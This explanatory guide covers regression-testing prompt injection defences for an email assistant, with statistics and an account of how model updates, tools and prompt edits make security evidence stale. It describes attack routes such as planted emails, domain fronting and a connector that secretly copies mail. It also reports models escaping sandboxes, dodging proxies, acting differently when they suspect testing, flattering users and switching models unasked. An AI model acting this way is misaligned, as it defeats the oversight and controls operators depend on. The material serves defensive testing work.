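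A failure in the live system is harder to store, because running the assistant again rarely reproduces it. *Chronicle* (2026) records the calls an agent makes, so a tester can run new code at chosen points and supply everything else from the recording. For the email assistant, the tester could replay a hijacked model's request to send a file and see what the new mail service does with it. In a benchmark of six recorded failures, full replay reproduced every run identically 20 times without calling a model. Partial replay, which runs some of the code anew, flagged all six failures in code without the fix and passed the fixed code. Such a test covers only the code around the model, since an old model's recorded request doesn't show what a new model would do.

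**The team then pins the configuration** so that only the change under test differs between versions. In *Agentic Behavior Engineering*, Song (2026) recommends a release manifest that lists the exact versions of the model, prompts, tool definitions, scoring rules and other parts deployed together. Each run also needs a record of its test cases, simulated tools and settings. If somebody corrects a test case, the team reruns both the old and the new version on the corrected set. When someone else hosts the model, pinning depends on the accuracy of the provider's version label, and Vyas and colleagues warn that hosted models may change without notice.

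The baseline is the result for the last accepted version. Running that version twice is useful because any difference between the two runs is noise. *Attributing Security Outcomes in LLM-Agent Evaluations* (2026) compared repeated runs of the same agent for seven undefended agents. When all the cases in a run shared one random seed (the number that starts the random choices), the variance of the attack success rate between runs was 1.7 times what the standard calculation predicts, so a team using the standard test on such runs would raise too many false alarms.

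Before the run, the team has to write down **how much worse the results may get**. For the two lists, the tolerance is zero. For the classifier, the team might accept a rise of three percentage points, as long as the overall limit of 20% still holds. The team should compare the new version with both the previous release and the version that earned the lab-validated label. Otherwise, small rises that are each within the margin could add up to more than the team meant to accept.

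### Comparing two bypass rates

The most obvious comparison uses a new random sample of attacks for each version. The number of attacks it needs depends on the test's power, which is the chance of detecting a rise of a given size if that rise is real. For 80% power and a two-sided significance level of 5%, the number per version is approximately

n = [1.96 × √(2p̄(1 − p̄)) + 0.84 × √(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂))]² / (p₂ − p₁)²

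where p₁ and p₂ are the old and new bypass rates and p̄ is their average. To detect a rise from 5% to 10%, the team needs about 435 trials per version. A one-sided test, which looks only for worsening, needs about 340.

The test needs more plans when the bypass rate starts near 15%. Detecting a rise to 20% takes about 905 plans per version. With 300 per version, the test reaches 80% power only if the rate climbs to about 24%, so it would often miss a smaller rise that still exceeds the team's own limit.

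The team can do better by sending the same 300 plans to both versions. Here is an invented result:

| | New version misses the plan | New version blocks the plan |
|---|---|---|
| **Old version missed the plan** | 35 | 10 |
| **Old version blocked the plan** | 25 | 230 |

The old version missed 45 plans and the new one misses 60. For 265 plans the two versions agree, and those plans carry no information about which is better. The evidence is in the 35 discordant pairs, where the versions disagree: 25 plans newly pass and 10 are newly blocked. If neither version were better, each disagreement would be equally likely to go either way, like the toss of a coin. McNemar's exact test calculates how often 35 tosses would split at least as unevenly as 25 to 10:

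p = 2 × [C(35,0) + C(35,1) + … + C(35,10)] / 2³⁵ ≈ 0.017

C(35,k) is the number of ways to choose k items from 35. A p-value of 0.017 is good evidence that the classifier has got worse. An analyst who ignored the pairing and compared 45 in 300 with 60 in 300 as separate samples would get a p-value of about 0.11 and probably approve the release.

Kotawala (2026), in *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*, measured the saving on 40 pairs of models from a public leaderboard. The paired test needed fewer questions by a median factor of 2.15. For two versions of a control, his formula becomes

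n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (d − δ²) / δ²

where d is the share of discordant pairs and δ is the difference to detect. With the numbers from the table it gives about 360 plans, compared with 905 for separate samples. Kotawala also found an easy mistake. Three of the five calculators and formulas he checked give a sample size that is only half what it should be if the user adjusts their output for pairing in the seemingly obvious way. In his example, the user would plan for 515 questions and need 1,028.

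McNemar's test still assumes that the pairs are independent, so ten rewordings of one plan provide less evidence than ten different plans. When Kotawala grouped the questions in a second benchmark by subject, the benchmark was too small to separate six of nine closely ranked model pairs, up from four.

Running each plan once per version can also waste information if the control's answers vary. *Attributing Security Outcomes* tested this by splitting 12 runs of one agent into two groups of six and making some attacks fail throughout one group to imitate a small improvement. A McNemar test on one run from each group detected a three-point effect 29.5% of the time, while a test that used all 12 runs detected it every time. For a two-point effect, the detection rates were 12.8% and 74.5%. The paper offers these rates only as an illustration, because the effects were artificial and came from a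 single agent. But they are a good reason to send each plan several times to a classifier whose answers vary, and to compare the plan's average result on the two versions.

### When the difference isn't significant

A non-significant difference on a small test set does not show that a control is as good as before, because the test can detect only large changes. If three of 40 plans newly pass and one is newly blocked, McNemar's test gives p = 0.63. Yet the measured bypass rate has risen by five points, and the data are compatible with a rise of about 13. *DreamBench-SWE* (2026), a benchmark of memory in software agents, records one such result in its glossary of statistical terms as a "failure to reject" and adds that this is not a claim that the two systems are equivalent.

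To show that a new version is not much worse, the team needs a non-inferiority test. This test reverses the burden of proof. It starts from the assumption that the new version is worse by at least the tolerated margin, and the data have to rule that out. If b plans newly pass and c are newly blocked out of n, the upper limit of a one-sided 95% interval for the worsening is roughly

U = (b − c)/n + 1.645 × √(b + c − (b − c)²/n) / n

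The new version passes if U is below the margin. The table applies this rule to three invented releases, each with 300 plans and a margin of three points. Release A is the one from the previous table.

| Release | Newly pass | Newly blocked | Change in bypass rate | McNemar p | Upper limit on worsening | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 25 | 10 | +5.0 points | 0.017 | 8.2 points | Block |
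| B | 12 | 8 | +1.3 points | 0.50 | 3.8 points | Investigate |
| C | 5 | 9 | −1.3 points | 0.42 | 0.7 points | Accept |

B and C both show "no significant difference", but only C has passed a test of being nearly as good as before. The team needs to test B on more plans. If B really is no worse and the versions keep disagreeing on about 7% of plans, a sample of roughly 460 plans would give B an 80% chance of passing. With a margin of five points, 165 plans would be enough.

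The absolute limit needs a separate check. Release B missed 49 of 300 plans, and the upper end of the ordinary 95% interval for that rate is about 21%, just over the 20% limit in the control claim. So although B passes the comparison with a five-point margin, it would still be unclear whether B meets the limit.

Equivalence is hard to show even with fairly large samples. *MisconceptDialogue* (2026), a study of language models as maths tutors, compared conditions with 530 dialogues each. Two conditions differed by 1.5 points, and the data could rule out a difference of ten points but not one of five.

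The decisions in the last column resemble the three verdicts (pass, fail and inconclusive) in *AgentAssay* (Bhardwaj, 2026), a framework for regression testing of AI agents. A version fails if it is significantly worse and the drop is at least as large as the stated minimum. Release A meets both conditions. A pass requires a non-significant result and enough power to detect the minimum drop, which is a weaker standard than a non-inferiority test. For example, in a test with 90% power to detect a ten-point drop, a measured drop of 5.5 points could be non-significant and the version would pass, even though the upper limit on the drop would be about 11 points.

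The deterministic cases do not need this calculation, because any failure blocks the release. For safety rules, Song requires every case to succeed in each of three to five repeated runs, a measure called pass^k. This requirement is sensible for the recipient check, but a classifier that misses 15% of plans would never pass. It also does not reliably detect rare faults, since a case that fails 5% of the time still succeeds five times in a row in 77% of releases.

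Song also wants separate results for each kind of scenario. In a constructed example, an edited prompt raises a moderation agent's overall score from 91.0% to 93.5%, but the agent now approves three of 20 reviews that contain personal data, where the old version approved none. A team that looked only at the overall score would have released the new version.

### Research on agents that change

AgentAssay is one of the more elaborate attempts to make agent regression tests affordable. In the paper, Bhardwaj estimates that one check of 50 scenarios, with 100 trials each at $5 to $15 per trial, would cost $25,000 to $75,000. He saves money mainly by using Wald's sequential probability ratio test. After each trial, the tester updates a running total that measures whether the results fit an acceptable pass rate better than a lower one, and stops once the total crosses a limit in either direction.

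In the experiments, agents built on up to five models did shopping, customer support and programming tasks. The study took 7,605 trials and cost $227. Sequential tests stopped after an average of 22 trials, compared with 100 for fixed-size tests.

That saving is close to the best case. Every agent passed every trial, so the test ended about as early as it could. For an agent whose true pass rate is right at a 90% threshold, Bhardwaj's formulas predict a little over 50 trials. The fixed test in the comparison may have been too small, because his sample-size formula gives 189 trials for an example where he states 109.

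The study's main claim is that "behavioral fingerprinting" has 86% power where pass/fail testing has none. A fingerprint summarises how an agent worked, including which tools it used and how much text it produced. Since no pass rate fell in the experiments, pass/fail tests had no regression to find, and the 86% measures sensitivity to changes in style and procedure. Such changes might be an early warning or harmless. Experiments with planted regressions were still in preparation, and Bhardwaj says he didn't evaluate agents under attack. The study is therefore better evidence about the cost of testing than about whether the tests would catch a weakened security control.

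*AgentEval* (2026) comes closer to measuring detection. It scores each step of an agent's work separately, and the paper tests this on six kinds of simulated model update in 18 combinations with different workflows. Of the regressions it flagged, 88% were real (its precision), and it flagged 94% of the real ones (its recall). Scoring only the final result would have needed four times as many test cases for the same statistical power. In a pilot with working teams, AgentEval flagged 23 regressions, of which eight were genuine, 12 borderline and three false, so its precision was between 35% and 87%, depending on how the borderline cases are counted. In one of the paper's examples, a team replaced a structured instruction with free-form text, the tool flagged worse arguments in an account-lookup step, and the team reverted the change within hours.

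For the goal-lock classifier, the most relevant work is *Alteron* (2026), which tests successive versions of text classifiers. It uses metamorphic tests, which alter an input in a way that should have a predictable effect on the answer. For example, adding a polite greeting to an off-task plan shouldn't make the classifier approve it. In a pilot with four model versions and nine dataset profiles, Alteron found regressions that didn't show up in ordinary accuracy. Retraining a model, or compressing it to use less compute, could make its behaviour worse without lowering its accuracy. A security team can use these tests to expand a small set of labelled plans, although the variants of one plan are again not independent.

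None of these studies measures how well a test suite detects a weakened prompt injection defence over a series of real releases, which the fifth label is supposed to record.

### Running the suite at each release

Most software teams already have a pipeline that builds and tests every change automatically, and it can run a security suite too. Promptfoo, one tool made for this, tests applications for prompt injection, data leakage, jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to break its rules) and unsafe use of tools, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to acquire Promptfoo to expand AI application testing capabilities* (2026). Schneider recommends it for regression testing because it runs in release pipelines or on a schedule and maps its findings to public lists of AI attacks. According to his April 2026 description, it had no built-in chart of the bypass rate over time, but a team could build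 one from its output. The team also has to supply the paired comparison and the margin, or at least check the tool's criteria for passing a run.

On 9 March 2026, OpenAI announced an agreement to buy Promptfoo. The parties didn't disclose the terms, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Buying AI Security Startup Promptfoo to Safeguard Agents* (2026). OpenAI plans to build the technology into Frontier, its platform for running AI agents, once the purchase is final. In Webster and D'Angelo, *Promptfoo is joining OpenAI*, the founders promise that the tool will remain open source, though they wrote this before the purchase was complete. A company whose assistant runs on an OpenAI model may not want to rely only on OpenAI's software to test it. Because the code is open, the company can at least inspect it, keep a fixed version and add its own attacks.

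### How a suite goes stale

A suite that passes every time may no longer be a useful test, because attackers change their methods while the stored plans stay the same. *AutoPI* (2026) quotes a model developer's warning that fixed sets of known attacks "can provide a false sense of security". *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) advises searching for new attacks before each major release and storing the ones that work. Adding cases makes the bypass rate incomparable with earlier ones, so the team should also run the old version on the new cases.

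Song proposes only adding regression cases, except that experts may update or retire an obsolete one after a review. Nobody may drop a failing case to get a release through. This rule prevents cheating, but it means the suite keeps growing.

Developers may also fit the classifier to the 300 stored plans, as they can with any fixed set of attacks. Testing on a held-out set that they can't see reveals this. A classifier that misses 5% of the stored plans and 14% of comparable held-out plans has probably been fitted to the stored ones. Song restricts access to part of the test data for this reason. When a developer has to look at a protected case to find a bug, the case moves to the ordinary suite and a new one replaces it. Every reported score still reveals a little about the held-out set, so a team that tries 50 variants and keeps the one with the best held-out score has started to fit that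 set too.

The judge can change as well. The automatic judge in the lab-test example reported a bypass rate of 15% when the classifier's true rate was 11.8%. If an updated judge wrongly counts 10% of stopped attacks as bypasses instead of 5%, the reported rate rises to about 19.4% even though the classifier hasn't changed. An update that made the judge count fewer attacks as bypasses could also hide a real regression.

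The team should therefore freeze the judge's model, instructions and settings throughout a comparison. When the provider retires that model, the team can rescore the stored outputs of the old agent version with the new judge and use those scores as the baseline. This works only if the team kept the outputs as well as the percentages.

Cost is the most common reason for not running a suite. The boundary messages take seconds and can run on every change. Even the eight planted emails, at five runs each, might take between 45 minutes and three and a half hours if the assistant is about as fast as the web agents in the *ANGLER* study. Song proposes running 5% to 15% of the cases on each change, always including every safety scenario and all previously fixed failures. The full suite runs before a release, with the protected cases as a final comparison. He warns against testing with a cheaper model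 to save money, because models differ in how well they follow instructions. Testing the classifier on a small model therefore doesn't test the control that a team deploys on a large one.

### How many versions are enough

Schneider sets no minimum number of versions, and nobody else has established one. Two would satisfy his wording. A longer record is better evidence, though perhaps weaker than it seems. If each release has the same chance of breaking a control and the control survives six in a row, the zero-failure formula used for the lab test gives a 95% upper confidence bound of 39% on that chance.

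The versions tested also have to differ in ways that could affect the control. Tests on two releases that replaced the goal-lock classifier's model provide far more evidence about the classifier than tests on six releases that only changed the colour of a button. The label should therefore also mention what changed between versions, for example "regression-tested: 300-plan lab suite on six versions, two with a new classifier model; full drill on one version only".

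## How model updates, new tools and prompt changes undo earlier evidence

A test result applies to the version of the email assistant that was tested. Whether it still holds after a change depends on what changed and what the control relies on. Schneider's three triggers for retesting are model updates, new tools and modified prompts.

### Model updates

In the invented drill on the email assistant, planted text reached the model in 40 runs, and the model ignored it in 20. Suppose a new model follows the planted text every time. The goal-lock classifier then must check 40 hijacked plans instead of 20, and if it still misses 40% of them, 16 attacks reach node 4 instead of 8. The path is now more dangerous, although nobody has changed a control and the classifier's bypass rate is the same.

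The bypass rate could change too. The classifier judges plans that the assistant's model writes, and a new model may describe a theft in ways that the 300 lab plans don't cover. If the classifier runs on a language model, updating that model can change how it interprets its instructions. A more capable assistant may also complete attacks that its predecessor failed to finish. Many web agents in the *ANGLER* study started attacks but didn't complete them.

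Vyas and colleagues think an update is more likely to break the structure of a model's output than its reasoning. This can weaken a control that reads the output, because the control may look for a field that has been renamed. A similar mismatch kept Yin's recipient gate from checking emails.

The mail service's recipient check and the network gateway should be unaffected, since neither depends on the model. But a new model may send different requests. While monitoring Claude Opus 4.8, Anthropic found rare attempts, some successful, to get around a proxy that blocked certain websites during evaluations. One method was domain fronting, which presents a permitted address to the filter while the request goes to a different site behind that address. If testers tried only plain requests to unlisted hosts, they don't know whether the gateway stops domain fronting.

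A sound security barrier still holds against a more inventive model. An intermediate version of Claude Opus 5 tried a network trick similar to one that had worked for Mythos Preview in some training environments. Anthropic reports that the attempt failed because this sandbox lacked the vulnerability.

**Developers' own tests show that an update can have uneven effects.** Anthropic describes the safety tests for each major model in a long document called a system card. The cards for Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 report prompt injection results separately for three surfaces, or kinds of environment: coding, computer use (operating a graphical interface) and browser use. The table shows the share of attack attempts that succeeded when the model reasoned before acting and had no added safeguards.

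| Surface | Opus 4.7 | Opus 4.8 | Opus 5 | Mythos Preview | Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 2.34% | 7.03% | 0.56% | 0.0% | 0.45% |
| Computer use | 0.46% | 7.14% | 0.54% | 0.43% | 0.82% |
| Browser use | 40.0% | 31.5% | 3.70% | 5.9% | 29.7% |

Opus 4.8 resisted attacks better than Opus 4.7 in the browser but worse on the other two surfaces. The biggest change was in computer use, where the attacker's success rate per attempt rose about fifteenfold. With 200 attempts per test case, the attacker succeeded against Opus 4.7 in one of 14 cases and against Opus 4.8 in seven.

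Anthropic also tested the models with its safeguards on, including probes, which are small detectors that read a model's internal activity. The safeguards reduced Opus 4.8's coding rate to 2.09%, close to Opus 4.7's rate without them. In computer use, Opus 4.8's rate with safeguards was still 5.11%, compared with 0.61% for Opus 4.7 with safeguards. Anthropic calls the coding result a slight regression and considers it a better trade-off between robustness and false alarms. A customer whose control claim allows a rate of at most 1% still has to reject the update or add its own control, even though Anthropic's choice may be sensible for a company with millions of users.

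Another test in the same card better matches the email assistant, which mostly calls tools. Within 100 attempts, attackers succeeded 6.0% of the time against Opus 4.7 and 9.6% against Opus 4.8. With reasoning switched off, the rates were 4.8% and 14.4%. Anthropic warns that this benchmark has become too easy to measure its latest models well.

A single overall score isn't enough to compare models' resistance to prompt injection. On a general benchmark, attackers succeeded within 15 attempts 2.6% of the time against Mythos 5 and 5.9% of the time against Claude Sonnet 5. In the browser, without safeguards, 29.7% of attempts succeeded against Mythos 5 and 0.93% against Sonnet 5. A team that chose between them on the general benchmark would have picked the much weaker model for browsing without safeguards. With Anthropic's strongest set of safeguards, no browser attack succeeded against either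 model.

The comparison across versions isn't perfectly fair. Professional testers developed the browser attacks against Opus 4.7 and reused them on the other models, so newer models may look better partly because the attacks suited an older one. The coding attacker learned from Opus 4.6 and earlier models, so the fall from Opus 4.7 to Opus 4.8 is harder to attribute to attacks that suited one of them better. The figures behind the jump from Mythos Preview to Mythos 5 come from two different cards, and the test software may have changed between them.

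Changing a model's settings can also affect security, even if its version stays the same. Turning off reasoning raised Opus 4.8's coding rate from 7.03% to 17.44% but lowered its browser rate from 31.5% to 17.8%. A developer who turns off reasoning to save money could therefore strengthen one part of a product and weaken another.

Differences between suppliers are larger still. Gray Swan, a company that tests AI security, has a public tracker of how often attackers compromise a model within 15 attacks. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* gives 2.3% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon and 94.3% for Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL. Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* adds 64.7% for Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro. Models in the same product family can also vary a lot. In the Opus 5 card, Anthropic reports rates within 15 attempts of 20.0% for its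 competitor's GPT-5.6 Sol, 30.4% for the Terra variant and 43.9% for the Luna variant.

Resistance to prompt injection can also improve while other behaviour gets worse. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reports results similar to or better than Opus 5's on every prompt injection test. Yet in tests of agents without production safeguards, Opus 5.5 refused malicious requests less often than any other model in the comparison. A team that relies on refusals as a control needs separate test results for them.

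**An update may also change how often a model tries to bypass its controls.** Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) describes more than 1,800 scenarios in a deliberately weakened sandbox, most of which a model could solve only by escaping. Mythos 5 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 39% of the scenarios, Mythos 5.1 in 21% and Mythos 5.2 in 3.1%. A company that ran Mythos 5.2 for months without an escape might credit its sandbox when the model had really just made few attempts, and a later model may make more.

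The 3.1% could make the model look better than it is. Mythos 5.2 and its sister model Fable 5.2 voiced suspicion of being tested more often than any other recent Claude model did, which Anthropic says makes their behaviour in real use harder to predict. A team's own drill could have the same problem, since a copy of the email assistant with an invented mailbox may look like a test to the model.

Release tests can miss a change in behaviour. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, and the new version was noticeably sycophantic, flattering users and agreeing with them too readily. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later. It said that its standard evaluations had looked good and that the small group of users who tried the model had liked it. Some expert testers had felt that something was slightly off, but none of the release tests measured sycophancy.

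A similar change could affect the email assistant's resistance to prompt injection, although that episode didn't involve such an attack. A model that agrees too readily might accept a planted claim that the user has already approved a transfer. The regression suite would detect this only if one of its attacks includes such a claim.

### Changes the customer may not hear about

A company that rents a model can't always tell when the model has changed. Gulf News' *Outdated risk assessments could give corporate boards false assurance*, an opinion piece, argues that an outdated pass can be more dangerous than a failure, because people investigate failures but stop looking after a pass. In a survey commissioned by the author's organisation, only 34% of more than 800 leaders in compliance, risk and IT said their organisations kept a formal inventory of AI models. The other organisations would struggle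 to identify which test results an update affects, especially if the vendor doesn't announce it.

A product name may not identify the model version. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026) covers an October update to two existing models and includes a section on prompt injection. If the email assistant's log records only "GPT-6 Sol", nobody can later tell whether a drill used the version from before or after the update.

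A test result can become outdated even if the model version stays the same, because the provider can change the safeguards around the model. Anthropic compared old and improved safeguards on the same models in its browser extension. Attack success fell from 10.7% to 2.0% against Sonnet 4 and from 7.6% to 1.4% against Opus 4.5. These changes helped customers, but a provider can also loosen a safeguard, for instance because it blocks too much legitimate work. A customer who tested before the change would then have an inaccurate bypass rate on file, even though the recorded model version was still correct.

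When Fable 5.2's safeguards block a request, Anthropic serves a response from another model instead, Opus 4.8 for cybersecurity requests and Opus 5 for biology requests, according to Help Net Security. An email assistant that a team tested on Fable 5.2 could therefore handle some messages with a model the team never tested. An attacker might be able to cause the switch by mentioning hacking tools in a planted email. How often these switches happen also depends on the version, because Fable 5.2 blocked about 55% fewer requests than Fable 5.1 in early testing.

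Researchers have developed ways to detect silent changes from the outside. In *Model Equality Testing* (2024), Gao, Liang and Guestrin repeatedly send the same prompts to a hosted model and a trusted copy, then use a statistical test to decide whether both sets of answers could come from the same model. They tested 31 commercial services offering Meta's Llama models and found that 11 gave answers that differed from those of the version Meta had released.

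With a closed model, the team has no trusted copy to compare against, but it can save a set of answers on the day it tests its controls and compare later answers with those. A difference is a good reason to investigate, but it doesn't show whether any control has become weaker. Matching answers don't prove the system is safe either, since ordinary prompts may never trigger the safeguard that the provider changed.

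### New tools

A new tool can open a way around every existing control without weakening any of them. For example, a company might have an assistant that searches internal documents to answer employees' questions. It can read private data, but outsiders can't send it text and it can't send anything out. The team later connects it to a shared mailbox so that it can answer questions about customers, and a few months after that adds a tool that opens web links. A stranger can now email the assistant instructions to put a confidential figure into a web address and open it. The original attack tree doesn't include this path, so the attack can succeed without any of the tree's controls failing.

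Willison's lethal trifecta describes what happened: private data, untrusted text and an outward channel came together in one agent. In October 2025 Meta published a similar idea as a design rule, the Agents Rule of Two. It lists three properties:

- the agent processes untrustworthy input
- the agent can reach sensitive systems or private data
- the agent can change something or communicate externally

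An agent without human supervision should have no more than two of these three properties in a session: it reads untrusted text, it can see private data, and it can change things or send messages. The last property is broader than Willison's outward channel, because it includes an agent that can change passwords but can't send messages. Password changes are what got past Yin's confirmation gate. Willison objected that two properties can be dangerous, since an agent that reads untrusted text and can change things may do damage without seeing private data.

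Both formulations let a team spot a dangerous addition before testing anything. They don't show how well the agent resists attacks once it has the new tool, and an earlier bypass rate may then be badly out of date. Cross (2026), in *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense*, reports OpenAI's figures: GPT-6 Sol resisted 99.99% of direct injections and 97.13% of indirect ones, where the instruction arrives in outside content. The failure rate is nearly 300 times higher for indirect attacks. The two tests aren't identical, but a team that connects a mailbox to its assistant should stop relying on the direct-injection figure.

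The type of tool also affects whether attacks succeed. According to VentureBeat, none of 200 attempts succeeded against Claude Opus 4.6 in a restricted coding environment in February 2026. When the same model operated a graphical interface with extended reasoning, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time. Within 200 attempts, at least one succeeded 78.6% of the time without safeguards and 57.1% with them. Developers who add a tool for operating a desktop to a coding agent therefore can't rely on the result from the coding environment.

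In the email assistant, the tool-scope restriction at node 4 is the control most exposed to a new tool. A restriction based on a list of permitted tools for each task blocks the new tool until somebody adds it, while one based on a list of forbidden tools allows it immediately. The goal-lock classifier also needs testing, because it has never been given plans that use the tool. The assistant may also choose differently among its existing tools, because the new tool's description becomes part of the model's input.

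The mail service's recipient check should be unaffected as long as all email still passes through it. The same goes for the network gateway and web requests. But if the new link-opening tool runs on its vendor's servers, the only connection through the gateway is to the vendor, which is on the list. The vendor's server then contacts the attacker's website, so the data gets out even though the gateway still refuses unlisted hosts.

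**A tool can also change after the team has approved it.** In September 2025 the security firm Koi described postmark-mcp, a free connector that lets AI agents send email through the delivery service Postmark. It worked as advertised for 15 versions. Version 1.0.16 then added one line of code that sent the connector's author a blind copy (Bcc) of every email.

The email assistant's boundary tests include an unlisted "Bcc" address, which the company's mail service rejects. That result would not have helped here, because the connector sends its messages through Postmark, bypassing the company's mail service. A drill on version 1.0.15 would also have found nothing wrong. The company had to notice the tool's new version, which is hard if its software installs updates automatically.

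A malicious tool server can cause harm without changing its code, by adding a hidden instruction to the description of when and how to use the tool. The model reads the new description the next time it loads the tool. An approval therefore covers only the description and code version that were reviewed.

### Prompt changes

Developers edit prompts frequently, often just to improve the tone or shorten the answers. But a model processes the whole prompt together, so a line about style can also change unrelated behaviour.

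Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes a prompt change that caused a regression the company's initial tests missed. Shortly before releasing Opus 4.7, which tends to write at length, Anthropic added an instruction to the system prompt of its coding assistant, Claude Code, limiting text between tool calls to 25 words and final answers to 100 words unless the task needed more. It shipped the instruction on 16 April 2026, after several weeks of internal testing showed no regressions. When users complained about the product's quality, the company investigated by removing lines from the prompt one at a time and running a broader set of tests. One test showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and Anthropic withdrew the instruction on 20 April.

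The instruction was one of three changes behind the complaints. Willison (2026) notes that the faults were in the software around the models, not in the models themselves. Anthropic measured the quality of the assistant's work and didn't report an effect on security. Still, the case shows that weeks of testing can miss the effect of one harmless-looking line if the tests don't cover the behaviour it changes.

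The same edit could weaken the email assistant's goal-lock classifier, because a 25-word limit would give it much shorter plans to read. "Collect the attachments and send them to the address in the message" might shrink to "Process attachments." The classifier's software and settings would stay the same, but its lab result came from longer plans. Human reviewers would have a similar problem if the assistant also writes the summary on their approval screen.

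An instruction about tone can do more obvious damage. In July 2025, xAI's chatbot Grok posted antisemitic messages on the social network X. In its apology, xAI blamed a change to the code around the chatbot, active for about 16 hours, rather than the underlying model. The change added instructions for Grok not to be afraid of offending politically correct people and to reflect the tone and language of the post it was answering. xAI said these lines led the chatbot to follow users' extremist posts when it should have refused. Whoever wrote the tone instruction probably wanted livelier replies, but it also gave strangers' text more influence over the chatbot, which is what a prompt injection attacker wants.

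*When LLMs Jailbreak Themselves* (2026) isolates the effect of a single instruction. The paper first claimed to have found a new kind of attack, in which text about the agent's own identity made it answer questions outside its permitted subject. It corrected this claim after later experiments on Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash showed that an ordinary article containing the off-topic answer worked just as well. The cause was a line in the system prompt that discouraged refusals, and removing only that line reduced the effect to 0%. This is one independent researcher's work, but the method of removing one line and changing nothing else is worth copying.

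A protective instruction may also stop being useful when the model changes. Anthropic used to attach a reminder to every file that Claude Code opened, asking the model to consider whether the contents were malicious. Anthropic first removed the reminder for models where it had no measurable security benefit, and eventually removed it for all models. Evidence that such an instruction works therefore applies only to the prompt and model that were tested. A company that changes both at once, as Anthropic did in April, will find it harder to tell which change caused a problem.

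Prompt changes should not affect the recipient check or the network gateway, since neither reads the prompt. They should not affect the tool-scope restriction either, unless it relies on the model to identify the current task. In that case, an added instruction to be proactive could lead the model to treat a request for a summary as permission to search for related files, and the restriction would then allow file access.

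### Changes outside the three triggers

Schneider's list covers changes that usually have a release date, but changes without one can also make evidence outdated. Permission changes are a common example. Gulf News describes an agent that reviews purchasing requests and recommends exceptions for a person to approve. Later, the company lets it approve some exceptions itself. The model, tools and prompt can all stay the same, but when the agent makes a mistake, it now spends money instead of giving bad advice. Anthropic also lets developers update an agent's instructions and permissions mid-task, so permissions recorded at the start of a drill may differ from those in force when the attack reached node 4.

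**Retrieved data** changes every time somebody adds a document. Most additions don't matter to the email assistant's trust filter, but connecting a new source does. If the source is a folder where suppliers can upload files, for example, text from outsiders may arrive tagged with the trust level of an internal document, and the filter would apply its rule correctly to the wrong tag.

**Memory** grows with use, and tests can miss problems in old sessions, as they did with another of the three Claude Code faults. Anthropic had meant to clear the model's earlier reasoning once, when a user returned after more than an hour. A bug cleared it again on every later turn, and users noticed forgetfulness and odd tool choices. The bug passed code reviews, unit tests and end-to-end tests, partly because it affected only sessions that had been idle. Path-level drills on the email assistant would miss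 a similar fault if every run started with a new session.

The test itself can change too. In the Opus 4.8 card, Anthropic notes that some scores for older models differ from those in earlier cards because it updated the evaluation, so scores from different cards may not be comparable.

**Stronger attackers** make evidence out of date even if the system and the test stay the same. After Claude's latest models had resisted every attack from Gray Swan's automated attacker in coding environments, Anthropic and Gray Swan trained a stronger version. It succeeded in 7.03% of attempts against Opus 4.8, and at least once in 23 of 40 scenarios. The earlier attacks had failed because the attacker wasn't skilled enough. *GPT-Red* (2026) likewise reports that OpenAI's latest models had outgrown the usual robustness tests, so OpenAI trained a model to find new attacks. Human attackers improve too. According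 to iAfrica, Gray Swan's chief scientist, Zico Kolter, warns of long, code-like passages that models mistake for genuine instructions. If testers have tried a content scan only on plain sentences, they don't know whether it would catch such a passage.

An agent can also replace the model it runs on without anyone telling it to, as Irregular found in tests that TechRadar describes in *Irregular AI lab spots agents switching models without humans instruction*.

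## Deciding what to re-verify after a change

The simplest policy after a change is to repeat every test. For the email assistant, the team would have to produce and label 300 attack plans and 400 legitimate ones for the goal-lock classifier, do 200 drill runs, and hide seeded thefts in the reviewers' queue for 12 weeks. If developers edit the prompt every week, the 12-week approval test will span a dozen prompts and won't be completed for any of them.

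A team can save work by repeating only the tests whose results the change could alter. To do this, it has to know what each result depends on, and if it forgets a dependency, it skips a test it needed. Schneider recommends re-verifying only high-impact nodes, but he gives no method for working out which of those nodes a particular change affects.

### The Evidence Validity Register

Srivastava proposes such a method in his R-BED framework of November 2026. He calls it the Evidence Validity Register. Each record in it covers one piece of evidence, such as the lab test of the goal-lock classifier, and holds:

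- the claim, the test that supports it and the traces of that test
- the exact configuration, including the model, prompts, tools, permissions, data sources and memory
- the tested conditions, the date, the owner and the remaining uncertainty
- a review date and, optionally, a hard expiry date
- the events that invalidate the evidence and the reassessment that must follow
- the components the evidence depends on, and whether permission to run the system relies on it

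The record rates each dependency as critical, relevant or peripheral. Srivastava doesn't define these words any further. A workable reading is that a critical component could reverse the test result, a relevant one could shift it noticeably, and a peripheral one is unlikely to matter unless it changes a lot. When a component changes, somebody classes the change as patch, minor or major and looks up the effect on each record:

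| Size of the change | Critical dependency | Relevant dependency | Peripheral dependency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patch | Review | No effect | No effect |
| Minor | Retest | Review | No effect |
| Major | Invalid | Retest | Review |

"No effect" means that the team only notes the change. "Review" means that a person confirms that the evidence still holds. "Retest" means that the team must rerun the test before using the evidence for new decisions, although the evidence can support the existing permission to operate until a stated deadline. "Invalid" means that the evidence no longer supports its claim, and the claim goes back to "unresolved". If permission to run the system relies on evidence marked "retest" or "invalid", the person who gave that permission must look at it again.

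Srivastava's example is an invented customer-service agent that issues refunds and has four records. A major model update invalidates one record, marks one for retest and one for review, and leaves the fourth unchanged. A patch to the system prompt affects none of them. Because he chose the dependencies to reproduce a table in his earlier specification, the example shows how the lookup works but not whether it picks the right tests.

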